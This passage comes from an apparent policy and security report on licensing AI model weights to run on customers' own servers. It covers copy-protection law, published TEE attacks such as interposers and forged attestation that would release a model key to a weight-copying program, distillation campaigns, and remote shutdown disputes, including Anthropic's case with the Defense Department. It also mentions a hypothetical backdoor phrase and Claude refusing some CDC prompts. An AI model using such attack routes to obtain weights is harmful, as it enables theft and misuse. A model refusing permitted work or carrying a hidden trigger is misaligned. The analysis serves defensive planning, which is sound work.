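
Legislators tried to compensate for weak copy protection by banning attacks on it. In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) prohibits bypassing a measure that "effectively controls access to a work protected under this title". It also prohibits making or distributing tools for doing so. A person can break this law without infringing copyright.

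Article 6 of the European Union's 2001 Copyright Directive requires member states to ban circumventing copy protection and the tools for doing so. A separate, narrower directive on computer programs is aimed at people who distribute, or hold for commercial purposes, tools whose only intended purpose is to remove a program's protection.

In September 2026, Denuvo sued a person known as "voices38" under the US law over 26 games. VGC notes that the complaint lists a Discord ID, a Reddit account and seven Steam accounts, but no name. The defendant, who had released more cracked games since Denuvo drew up its list, replied online that everything would "continue as normal". Later that month, TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reported that a different group had shut down after a member cited the legal risk,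 which suggests that the law deters some attackers.

Section 1201 has also deterred researchers. Patat and colleagues blame it for the shortage of public studies of Widevine, and cite a list of more than 50 cases brought against research by 2016. They somewhat overstate the ban, because the statute has always included narrow exemptions for encryption research and security testing. The Librarian of Congress can also grant temporary exemptions every three years, and widened the one for good-faith security research in 2018. These temporary exemptions cover breaking a lock but not distributing tools to do it. In November 2020 Google had copies of a program containing a Widevine key removed from the code-sharing site GitHub.

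The EU directive's preamble says that its protection should not hinder cryptography research, though the details depend on national law. Clear exemptions are in model owners' interest because they need outsiders to test the chips that protect their weights, and a researcher who fears a lawsuit may leave a flaw for an attacker to find.

### Whether these laws cover weights

Section 1201 applies to locks on copyrighted works, and it is unsettled whether model weights are copyrighted. US copyright requires a human author and some creativity. Developers can argue for protection because they choose a model's design, training data and training method. But a computer calculates the weights and no person decides their values, which is a strong argument against protection.

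A model owner could instead rely on copyright in the program that loads the weights. People usually write at least part of that program, so it can have its own copyright, and an attacker who breaks into the TEE may gain access to both the program and the weights. A court might not accept this argument. In 2004 a US appeals court refused to let the printer maker Lexmark use section 1201 against a supplier of chips for rival toner cartridges, partly because any buyer of the printer could already read the program Lexmark claimed to be protecting. Encrypted weights are different because the buyer cannot read them without the key. But if the licensee can inspect the program, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend, the lock protects mainly the weights, whose copyright status is in doubt.

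In the EU, the answer also depends on whether weights count as a computer program, another kind of work or neither. Some owners might claim the EU's separate database right, but that right covers collections of independent items, and a single weight means little without the others.

The bank's developer has better options. It can use the contract to forbid attacks on the lock, and it can treat the weights as a trade secret, which doesn't need a human author. Encryption helps because the owner of a trade secret has to show that it took reasonable steps to protect it. These rights are most useful against the bank and anyone who knowingly receives stolen weights. They are less useful once the weights are public, because the secret is lost and most people using the weights never signed the contract.

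### How far the comparison applies to AI models

A studio sells to millions of strangers, while a model owner may have a few dozen licensees whose names it knows. If each of n holders has a chance p of releasing a readable copy, and they act independently, then

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Holders | Chance for each | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 film buyers | 1 in 100,000 | 99.995% |
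| 40 licensees | 1 in 100,000 | 0.04% |
| 40 licensees | 1% | 33% |
| 40 licensees | 5% | 87% |

Having few licensees helps a great deal to protect the weights, but only if each licensee is unlikely to leak them. A bank has more to lose than someone who copies a DVD, and the developer knows whom to sue. But a bank also has engineers and money, and the weights are worth far more than a film. An intruder or a dishonest employee could also attack the machine without the bank's approval. A developer that licensed its model to thousands of companies would lose much of the advantage of having few licensees.

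A model owner can have more control over servers than streaming services had over viewers' phones. Streaming services were reluctant to stop supporting old phones, but a model owner can approve two or three types of server and require prompt updates by contract. If a flaw in the chip has no software fix, the parties also have to agree in the contract who buys the replacement. A server's TEE protects keys considerably better than the ordinary memory used by the software players that leaked AACS keys.

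The size of a model's files protects it less than one might expect. In 2002 many people still used 56-kilobit modems, which took about 28 hours to download a 700-megabyte film. A 100-megabit connection can download a model with a trillion weights, or 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per weight, in about 22 hours. A dishonest licensee could also carry the model out of the building on a pocket-sized drive. Running the model is harder than copying it because it needs several expensive GPUs, so the most likely users of a stolen model are companies, governments and well-funded criminal groups rather than households.

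A studio loses some sales when a film leaks, and it can usually absorb the loss. The developer of a fraud-detection model probably could too, because most banks would rather pay for support and updates than run a stolen copy. But a leaked model can also harm people who had no part in the licence, because whoever obtains it can retrain it, remove its safeguards and use it against them. Copy protection as strong as that on Blu-ray discs would therefore not be enough for a model that can do serious harm.

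## How weights or their capabilities can still escape

Attackers broke several film copy-protection systems by reading keys from players they owned. The bank likewise owns the server that runs the licensed model, and the developer relies on the server's TEE to stop the bank's engineers from reading the key. Researchers have broken that protection several times since 2025. The weights could also leak through a person with access to them or a flaw in the approved program. A rival could also copy much of what the model can do using only its answers.

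### Circuit boards that defeat memory encryption

A TEE encrypts data on its way from the processor to the server's plug-in memory modules. In current server chips this encryption has two weaknesses. The same data written to the same address always gives the same encrypted text, so an observer can recognise repeated values. The processor also cannot detect when it reads back an older version of the data. Both weaknesses came from the need to protect much more memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) traces the first to a redesign of Intel's SGX that raised its limit from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

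Researchers have exploited these weaknesses with interposers, small circuit boards that fit between a memory module and its socket. Some interposers only record the traffic, while others interfere with it. In the table, TDX and SEV-SNP are Intel's and AMD's TEEs for whole virtual machines, and DDR5 is the newer type of memory.

| Attack | Memory | TEEs affected | Cost of equipment | Main result |
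|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | Theft of an attestation key within 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Theft of Intel attestation keys |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | $159 | Access to protected memory and forged attestation on TDX |

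SecurityWeek reports the cost of WireTap, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports how long the attack took. The price of the Battering RAM device comes from KU Leuven, one of the universities behind it.

Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for equipment of this kind. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) report in *DDRop* that the parts for their attack cost about a thousandth of that, excluding labour and development. They have also published the board designs and software, so a later attacker would not have to repeat most of the research. The attacker still needs control of the server's software and brief physical access to install the board, but a licensee that runs its own server has both.

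### What a stolen attestation key allows

The theft of attestation keys is the most damaging of these results for a model owner. Chuang and colleagues took such keys from fully updated Intel machines. With one, an attacker can sign evidence for any program on any computer. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the attack took about 15 minutes. The forged evidence passed at Intel's highest trust level even though it contained nonsensical measurements.

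A key broker cannot detect the forgery, because the signature is valid. The evidence can include the approved measurement, the current nonce and a transport key that the attacker controls, so it passes every check. The attacker can use a signing key from any server of an approved type, without opening the licensed one, unless the custodian accepts only particular chips.

The attack also undermined NVIDIA's GPU attestation, without needing a GPU's signing key. Chuang and colleagues presented genuine evidence from a GPU in a different computer as their own, then ran programs with no TEE protection. GPU attestation relies on the processor's TEE to show which machine the GPU belongs to, so an attacker who can forge the processor's evidence can misrepresent this. An interposer on the processor's memory does not reach the GPU's own memory, where most of the weights sit, but the model key passes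 through the processor first, and that key is enough to open the encrypted file.

On AMD chips, the same team extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, but not the chip's attestation key. The attack worked despite ciphertext hiding, a feature AMD added to stop an administrator from reading memory even in encrypted form.

DDRop forges attestation without stealing a key. It changes the recorded measurement of a virtual machine that the attacker controls, and Intel's firmware then signs the false record. Intel's stricter memory mode prevents some of the DDRop team's other attacks, such as reading another customer's virtual machine, but it does not prevent this forgery. The forgery alone would be enough for a dishonest licensee, because the broker would send the model key to a program that the licensee had written to save the decrypted weights.

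Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found another weakness, in a protocol that combines attestation with ordinary encrypted connections. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that they tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection. None stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine after the client had checked a secure one. The flaw affected Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp. A model owner who sends keys over such a connection faces the same risk as a WhatsApp user sending a message, because the protocol checks the server's software but not its location.

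### Why chip makers exclude physical attacks

Intel and AMD both said these attacks fall outside the protection their chips are meant to provide. Intel (2025) did not plan to issue a CVE, the public number that identifies a security flaw, for WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintained that position when the attack extended to its newer processors, up to the Xeon 6. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said AMD planned no mitigations.

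The exclusion makes sense for public clouds, the market these chips were designed for, where one company owns the building and administers the servers. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), the design relies on that company not to attack the hardware, but protects against its administrators and their software. A cloud company has guards, locked racks and a reputation to protect, and it gains little by stealing from a customer.

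Another reason is that no update can change the memory encryption in existing processors, according to Intel, as reported by Chuang and colleagues. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic for now. Chip makers do fix some physical weaknesses when a firmware update is enough. In December 2025 AMD released updates against one physical attack, although its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the attack as outside AMD's threat model.

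The assumption behind the exclusion does not hold under a locked licence, because the licensee controls the building and can take a server out of service for a weekend without anyone outside noticing. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which proposes using TEEs to check proprietary software, recommends that a neutral third party host the machine, so that neither side has both physical access and a reason to cheat. The bank in the example could not do this, because the law requires it to keep its records in its own data centre.

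The custodian could instead record the identity of each licensed chip before delivery and refuse all others. Some blockchain projects are adopting such lists, according to Chuang and colleagues. A key stolen from a second-hand server would then be useless, and an attacker would have to tamper with the bank's own machine. The developer could make that harder with seals, cameras and unannounced inspections. These measures would deter a bank that feared being caught, but they could not recover weights copied before an inspector found the broken seal.

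### Attacks that need no physical access

Some recent attacks need only control of the server's software, which every licensee that administers its own server has. Chip makers treat these as real flaws and usually fix them.

In November 2026, researchers published two attacks, Mior and Skyfall, against AMD's SEV-SNP. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how a team at ETH Zurich used Mior to read and change a protected virtual machine's memory, succeeding in all 1,000 attempts. The team also made a malicious virtual machine present the measurement of a harmless one. Mior leaves part of a table of memory permissions unprotected during start-up. Two earlier attacks by some of the same researchers, RMPocalypse and Fabricked, also corrupted that table, and AMD's repair for Fabricked did not stop Mior.

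Skyfall, an attack by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, recovered a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine. The researchers had altered the machine to make the key easier to catch, but they expect an existing technique to work on an unaltered one. AMD dated its first fixes for Skyfall and another attack, Mior, 12 August. It planned to send server makers the complete firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December, so some servers probably remained exposed after the attacks became public.

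The custodian can respond by refusing to renew leases on servers with old firmware. This works only if a chip cannot misreport its firmware version, and AMD designed its attestation keys to prevent that. The chip starts with a secret seed and applies a one-way function to it repeatedly, with more repetitions for older firmware. Someone who steals an old version's key can calculate the keys of even older versions, but not those of newer ones.

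Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the seed itself from EPYC Milan, the first AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. With the seed, they could produce valid evidence for any firmware version. They got in through a flaw in the processors' permanent start-up code. AMD had disclosed that flaw in 2021, and responded that the new attack required no action because it depends on the flaw. But a custodian cannot tell from the evidence whether a Milan server is updated or compromised, so the safe course is to remove Milan from the approved list. A bank with Milan servers would then have to replace them or lose access to the model.

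### Insiders and flawed code

An employee of the owner may be able to steal the weights without defeating any lock, because the owner keeps readable weights for training and testing and makes every licensee's copy from them. Locked licences do not reduce that risk, and they add staff who prepare the encrypted files and manage the approved list.

An administrator at the custodian could steal a key or, less conspicuously, approve the measurement of a program that copies the weights. The key broker would then release the key to that program as usual and record a successful check. Requiring two people to approve every change to the list of approved measurements would help, as would sending the owner a copy of each change.

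The approved program has to process whatever prompts and files the licensee sends, using software that is large and changes often. A flaw in that software might let a specially made input run code inside the TEE. The program's measurement would not reveal this, because it is taken at start-up. The source review that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend helps honest parties find such flaws, but it also helps a dishonest licensee find them.

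An owner can slow this kind of theft in its own data centre by restricting outgoing traffic. The bank's answers total 35 million tokens a day, which is roughly 70 megabytes at about 2 bytes of information per token. A thief limited to that much traffic would need 1,000 days to remove 70 gigabytes of weights. But the bank runs the network on its own premises, where copying the same weights to a nearby server over a 10-gigabit connection would take about a minute.

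### Copying a model from its answers

Distillation, which trains a new model on another model's answers, requires no key and no access to the weights. Companies often legitimately distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026. That traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven China-based developers, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic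 Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

These claims come from a competitor, but US agencies have made similar ones. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six companies, including all four in Anthropic's figures. The agencies describe billions of tokens taken from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They say the companies shared subscriptions among teams of developers, used resellers to hide their identity and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one.

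A compute budget would have limited these campaigns more than the account checks did. If an exchange uses 1,000 tokens on average, which is consistent with the agencies' "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", the bank's cap of 3 billion tokens allows 3 million exchanges in 90 days.

| Campaign | Tokens at 1,000 per exchange | Time needed under the bank's cap |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's busiest day | 3 billion | 90 days |
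| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | 16 billion | 16 months |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 billion | 12 years |

To match Alibaba's total within 90 days, a company would need about 50 such licences. The owner would notice 50 licence applications more readily than thousands of false accounts, and could check each applicant's identity. Price is a weaker barrier. At $5 per million tokens, for example, 151 billion tokens would cost $755,000, whereas training a large model might cost $100 million.

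The cap is also much less effective when the copier wants only one skill. According to the agencies, DeepSeek targeted particular abilities such as reasoning. A few million well-chosen answers about fraud might be enough to train a useful fraud-detection model, and the bank's normal allowance would cover them. Reducing the allowance has limited effect. By Cheng and colleagues' formula, training on a quarter as many answers roughly doubles the error, which may still be acceptable to the attacker.

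Owners of hosted models can look for suspicious patterns in the prompts, but the bank's developer has agreed not to see them. As a compromise, a detector could run inside the TEE and report only a score to the developer, though the bank's ordinary overnight batches might look much like distillation. The program can also withhold the model's intermediate reasoning, which the agencies say these companies tried to extract.

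### Encrypted copies that outlast the licence

After the licence ends, the encrypted weights stay on the bank's disks and in its backups. The bank can promise to delete them, but nobody can confirm that it has deleted every copy. The encryption therefore has to remain secure for as long as the weights are worth stealing.

The method that protects the model key on its way from the broker to the TEE is probably a greater risk than the cipher on the file itself. Standard ciphers with 256-bit keys have no known practical attack, even with a quantum computer, but the message carrying the key crosses the bank's network, and the bank can record it. Anyone who breaks the method in 2036 could open a message recorded in 2026, take out the key and decrypt the file. Re-encrypting the weights for later licences would not protect the copy already delivered.

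Many systems still use methods for this step that a large quantum computer could break. NIST has standardised a replacement, ML-KEM, which relies on hard problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM uses lattices with extra structure to run fast, and an attacker might one day find a shortcut that exploits this structure.

In March 2025 NIST chose HQC as a backup method in case somebody finds a weakness in ML-KEM. HQC relies on error-correcting codes, normally used to repair damaged messages, rather than on the lattices that ML-KEM uses.

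The older methods are now the worse choice for a model owner, but the new ones are not certain to last for decades either. Before the first delivery, the custodian should protect the model key with ML-KEM and a second method that does not use lattices, so that an attacker has to break both. A broken signature method is easier to recover from than a broken encryption method, because the custodian can stop accepting the old signatures, but broken encryption also exposes everything the bank has already recorded.

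### Who is deterred

An ordinary company could afford the equipment for any of the published attacks. It would also need engineers willing to break the law and managers willing to risk a lawsuit for a model they can already use under licence. Most companies would probably not try. The lock also stops a much easier theft, in which an employee copies a readable file. Distillation is more tempting, because it looks like normal use and the developer cannot see the prompts.

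A determined criminal group has less to lose. It could set up a company to apply for a licence, or bribe a technician to install an interposer, since DDRop needs only one brief visit. Checks on applicants and a list of approved chips would make both harder. To profit from the weights, the group would also need buyers or expensive GPUs of its own. All this may be too much trouble for a fraud-detection model, but a model that could break into banks would be worth much more effort.

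A state can do all of this, and it can also recruit staff at the owner or the custodian, intercept servers during delivery, and store encrypted weights until somebody breaks the encryption. A government could also order a licensee in its own country to hand over a server. De Meulemeester and colleagues list access compelled by law enforcement among the ways an attacker could reach one. Today's TEEs would delay a state with a hardware laboratory but are unlikely to stop it. An owner that fears theft by a state should keep the weights in a building it guards itself and offer the customer a hosted service instead.

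## What happens to customers when a supplier can switch them off

The locks that protect a licensed model also let its developer stop a bank from using it for fraud checks, even if the bank has done nothing wrong. Suppliers of music, games, software and farm machines have had similar power since at least 1990, and their customers' chances of a remedy have depended largely on why the supplier cut them off.

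### Products that suppliers stopped supporting

Microsoft closed its MSN Music shop in 2006 but kept issuing licence keys for the songs it had sold. In April 2008 it told customers that it would stop doing so on 31 August. The songs would then play only on the computers and operating systems customers already had, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft to end support for MSN Music DRM* (2008). In the notice, quoted in Streaming Media's *When DRM Key Servers Vanish Where Do Users Turn*, Microsoft explained that existing keys would not expire, but that a new computer, or an upgrade from Windows XP to Vista, would need a new key for every song. Customers could move their songs to at most five computers before the deadline, or burn them to CDs, which removed the copy protection.

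The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in an open letter (EFF, 2008). It doubted that every copyright owner would consider the CD copies lawful, and asked for a public apology and for refunds or replacement files. Microsoft gave way in June and promised to keep issuing keys until at least the end of 2011, as Streaming Media's *Microsoft Lets the Music Play* reports. Yahoo then announced, in a notice Streaming Media also quotes, that its own music store would close on 30 September 2008. After complaints about the loss of its key servers, Yahoo offered customers coupons or refunds.

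A model that needs its key only at start-up would fail in much the same way as these songs, and a leased one would stop sooner. The bank also couldn't save a readable copy of the weights, as the music buyers could with their songs, because no owner would allow it.

The French publisher Ubisoft sold the racing game *The Crew* from 2014. Even people who played alone needed a connection to Ubisoft's servers, so the whole game stopped working when the company shut the servers down on 31 March 2024. Ubisoft offered refunds only to recent buyers. The shutdown led the YouTube creator Ross Scott to start Stop Killing Games, a campaign to make publishers leave games playable when support ends. By early 2026 its European petition had about 1.3 million verified signatures, enough that the European Commission must respond, though it does not have to propose a law. Buyers of *The Crew* did not get the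 game back, though Ubisoft added an offline mode to the sequel in 2025.

### Amazon's deletion of Orwell's books

In July 2009 Amazon deleted copies of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindle e-readers because the company that had uploaded the books did not hold the US rights. Amazon refunded customers, but a student who had been writing notes on *Nineteen Eighty-Four* found them useless without the text and sued.

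Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, apologised, and the company offered to restore the books or pay $30. To settle the lawsuit, it paid $150,000 and promised not to delete books from US customers' Kindles again except in limited cases, such as under a court order or to remove harmful code.

A model owner could make a similar mistake, for example by training a model on data it had no right to use. A refund of the licence fee would not cover the bank's work on prompts, tests and staff training for that model.

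### Logisticon's dispute with Revlon

Logisticon, a Californian company, supplied software that ran warehouses for the cosmetics maker Revlon. Revlon was unhappy with the software and withheld a payment of about $180,000. One night in October 1990, Logisticon dialled into Revlon's computers and disabled the software. By Revlon's account, this closed two distribution centres for about three days and held up some $20 million of deliveries. Logisticon restored the software, Revlon sued, and the companies settled on undisclosed terms.

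The delayed deliveries were worth about 110 times the unpaid bill. A customer in that position has a strong reason to pay first and argue later, even if it is right about the software. The bank would face the same pressure in its fee dispute, because undetected fraud could soon cost it more than the fee.

### Theft, war and sanctions

In 2022 Russian soldiers took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. News reports said that some of the machines reached Chechnya, more than 1,000 kilometres away, where the thieves found they had been locked remotely. The lock did not return the machines to the dealer, and the thieves could still sell them for parts. Such a lock would work better on an encrypted AI model, because no part of the model is useful without the key.

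In July 2025, Microsoft suspended service to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft owns 49%, shortly after the European Union imposed sanctions on the company. Nayara's staff lost access to their Outlook email and Teams accounts, even though India did not apply the sanctions and Nayara said it had paid for its licences in full. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court and moved its email to an Indian provider. Microsoft restored the service about a week after suspending it.

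Nayara could replace its email quickly because many companies sell similar services. A bank that had tuned its fraud checks to one model would need longer to switch to another.

### Anthropic's limits on Chinese-owned companies

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from countries where it does not sell Claude, including China. The rule applies wherever the owned company operates. Anthropic argued that a government could force such companies to share data or help its intelligence services, and that the companies could use Claude to build competing models through distillation.

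The companies lost access to a hosted service, so Anthropic did not have to disable anything on their premises. Their practical remedy was to find another supplier. A locked licence with a short lease would let a model's owner apply such a new policy to customers' own servers too. If a Chinese group bought the bank partway through its licence, the bank could become ineligible without changing how it used the model. The contract should therefore specify whether new eligibility rules apply before the current term ends.

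### The US Department of Defense and Claude

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, dropped Anthropic as a supplier partly because it feared being switched off. The Department had been using versions of Claude made for national security work. Anthropic said in its complaint that Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Department's classified systems. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Department wanted permission for all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits.

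On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. In early March the Defense Department designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic (2026) notes in its appeal brief that the Department did this under two statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts.

The two sides' position on whether Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model changed as the cases went on.

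| Date in 2026 | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael | Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during military operations |
| 17 March | Michael's first declaration | Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation |
| 24 March | Michael's second declaration | Discusses only the risk from new versions of the model |
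| April | Anthropic's appeal filing | The company has no visibility into deployed models and no kill switch |
| Before the August ruling | The Department's later filings | Real-time access is not its "true concern"; Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version |

The April position comes from Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The rest are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which also describes how the Department received Claude. Anthropic supplied a finished model to the Department or one of its main contractors. The model did not change after that, and Anthropic could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To update it, Anthropic had to train a complete replacement, which the Department and its cloud providers tested before approving. Anthropic's executives gave this account, but the government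 did not dispute it.

The limits on use were therefore purely contractual, but they could still have delayed an operation if the Department obeyed them. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Department to call them in real time to request an exception.

On 27 August the district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. One of the statutes covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and the judge found no basis for suspecting that Anthropic planned to do either. She also found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

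The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority decided that the statute behind it, which covers manipulation by "any person", does not require a bad motive. The majority also rejected the argument that no kill switch existed, saying that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the Department cannot rely on systems that "remain trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

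Both courts' accounts of the technology can be right, because Anthropic could not stop the copy the Department already had but could decide how the next version behaved. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. The Department could test a new version and keep the old one if the new one failed, but an army that stays on an old model will eventually fall behind.

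The bank would be in a weaker position than the Department was. With a 24-hour lease, the developer could shut the model down within a day, or force a new version on the bank by taking the old one off the approved list. Anthropic could truthfully deny having a kill switch only because it had delivered Claude without this kind of lock.

Supporters of the Department's decision argue that a supplier's motive should not matter. According to the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a supplier that can withhold, alter or place conditions on critical technology creates a risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything. This is a good reason for a customer to refuse such a licence or insist on a backup, but a weaker reason to label the supplier a security risk, because many ordinary licences restrict use. The technology trade association CCIA warns in *D.C.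 Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors unsure which terms they can safely enforce.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the court will probably agree to the rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

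### Why an owner wants the power to stop

A model's owner has few other ways to deal with a licensee that stops paying. A lender can repossess a car and sell it, but the owner gains nothing by recovering a copy of a file it already has. The owner could sue for the fee, but a lawsuit may take a year, and the model would lose much of its commercial value in that time.

Theft and misuse can require a faster response. Suppose a bank employee sells access to a gang that uses the model to write convincing scam messages. If the owner had to give 15 days' notice, the gang and the bank could together use another 525 million tokens at the bank's normal rate. The owner cannot read the bank's prompts, so it would probably learn of the abuse late, from the police or a victim.

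An owner may also need to recall a faulty model. Months after delivery, testers might find that a particular phrase makes the model approve any transaction. The owner could replace a hosted model that afternoon, but a bank running its own copy might delay the update to avoid an interruption.

Some customers also benefit from the owner's power to end a licence. Without that power, the owner might refuse to deliver its best model and offer only a hosted service. A bank that cannot lawfully use a hosted service for customer records would then be unable to use the model for that work.

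### The law on electronic self-help

Lawyers call a supplier's remote disabling of a product "electronic self-help", because the supplier enforces its claim without going to court. Where no statute specifically covers it, the result depends heavily on the contract. In 1991 a US federal court in Minnesota accepted a supplier's right to deactivate a non-paying customer's software because the contract allowed it. In 1993 an English court convicted a software developer under the Computer Misuse Act for locking out a client over an unpaid bill when the contract gave him no right to do so.

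The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a model statute for US states completed in 1999, contained more detailed rules in section 816. Wiggin and Dana's *The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* and Wiggin and Dana's *E-Commerce UCITA The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* describe the main ones. In its original form:

- The licensee had to agree separately to the term that allowed remote disabling.
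- The supplier had to give 15 days' notice and explain the alleged breach.
- The licensee could ask a court to intervene quickly.
- The supplier could not disable the product, even with the licensee's agreement, if it had reason to know that this would seriously harm public health or safety or gravely harm the public interest.

A licensee could also claim consequential damages in some circumstances, including when the supplier had not given the required notice. These cover losses that follow from the shutdown, such as Revlon's delayed deliveries, and they deter a supplier from switching a customer off more than a refund does.

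Fifteen days may still be too short. According to a paper from the Association of Corporate Counsel (ACC), the notice first has to reach the right lawyer, who must then understand the dispute, hire local counsel, file for an injunction and get a hearing. In some parts of the country, courts could not schedule a hearing that quickly.

Critics of the provision wanted more than procedural limits. In *NCCUSL limiting UCITA self-help*, Richards (2000) relayed news that the drafters were restricting electronic self-help. They ruled it out for mass-market products that year and in 2002 changed the model statute to ban it altogether. Only Virginia and Maryland ever adopted UCITA, so section 816 is now more useful as a checklist for contracts than as a source of rights.

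A lease might escape such rules because the bank's developer would only have to withhold a renewal, whereas Logisticon accessed Revlon's computers to disable the software. Section 605 of UCITA dealt separately with automatic limits. It allowed a program to stop at the end of the contract's stated duration or after a stated number of uses, but it did not allow the supplier to use those limits as a remedy for breach. An owner could try to avoid this distinction by describing each 24-hour lease as a complete contract, so the bank should insist on wording that sets the licence term at, say, one year and treats the lease as a technical check within it.

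### When the owner goes bankrupt

A bankrupt owner may be unable to pay for the key service, or a buyer of its business may want to drop old licences. US bankruptcy law lets the trustee, who manages the bankrupt company's affairs, reject contracts under which both sides still have duties. In 1985 a federal appeals court decided that a licensee could lose its right to use a technology if the trustee rejected its licence.

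Congress responded in 1988 with section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code. If the trustee rejects a licence of intellectual property, the licensee can treat the contract as ended and claim damages, or keep its rights for the rest of the term by continuing to pay royalties. The Code's definition of intellectual property includes trade secrets, so the licensee of a model may qualify even if copyright does not protect the weights.

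The bank could keep its right to use the model and still be unable to open the file. Section 365(n) does not let a licensee force the bankrupt company to provide support or updates, and a court might put lease renewals in that category. The section does protect rights under agreements "supplementary" to the licence, which can include escrow agreements. The bank should therefore arrange, before any bankruptcy, for an outside custodian to hold the key and renew the lease.

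The protection also lasts only as long as the licence. On day 60 of a 90-day licence, the bank would have 30 days left, unless the contract gave it a right to extend. Bankruptcy courts in other countries may apply different rules, so a licensee should check the rules in the owner's country before signing.

### Protections a licensee can ask for

Some protections limit the owner's power to stop the model, while others only make it easier for the licensee to cope with a stop.

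| Protection | When it helps most | Effect on the owner's control |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Fee disputes and withdrawn products | Delays revocation |
| Key escrow with release conditions | Bankruptcy or abandonment | Transfers the decision on renewal once a condition is met |
| Guaranteed minimum term | Price rises and changes of policy | Removes the option of early non-renewal, except for agreed causes |
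| Public revocation log | Arbitrary or unequal treatment | Leaves the power intact but exposes its use |
| Fallback model from another developer | Any stop | None, though a threat to stop carries less weight |
| Permanent key to an older model | Any stop | Gives up revocation of that model |
| Right to modify the model | An owner that refuses to make changes | Largely gives up control of how the model behaves |

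The notice period should depend on how long the licensee needs to replace the model. The Department of Defense gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests that a large organisation may need about six months. At 35 million tokens a day, the bank would use 6.3 billion tokens in that time, so the owner should be able to charge for them. The custodian also has to keep renewing the lease during the notice period, or the licensee could lose the model before the period ends.

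An owner would not want to give criminals six months' notice, so the contract could require long notice for stops made for commercial reasons and none for theft or a serious danger to others. That would tempt an owner in a fee dispute to claim an emergency. It would help to require evidence before an emergency stop and to let the bank recover its losses if the owner's claim proved false.

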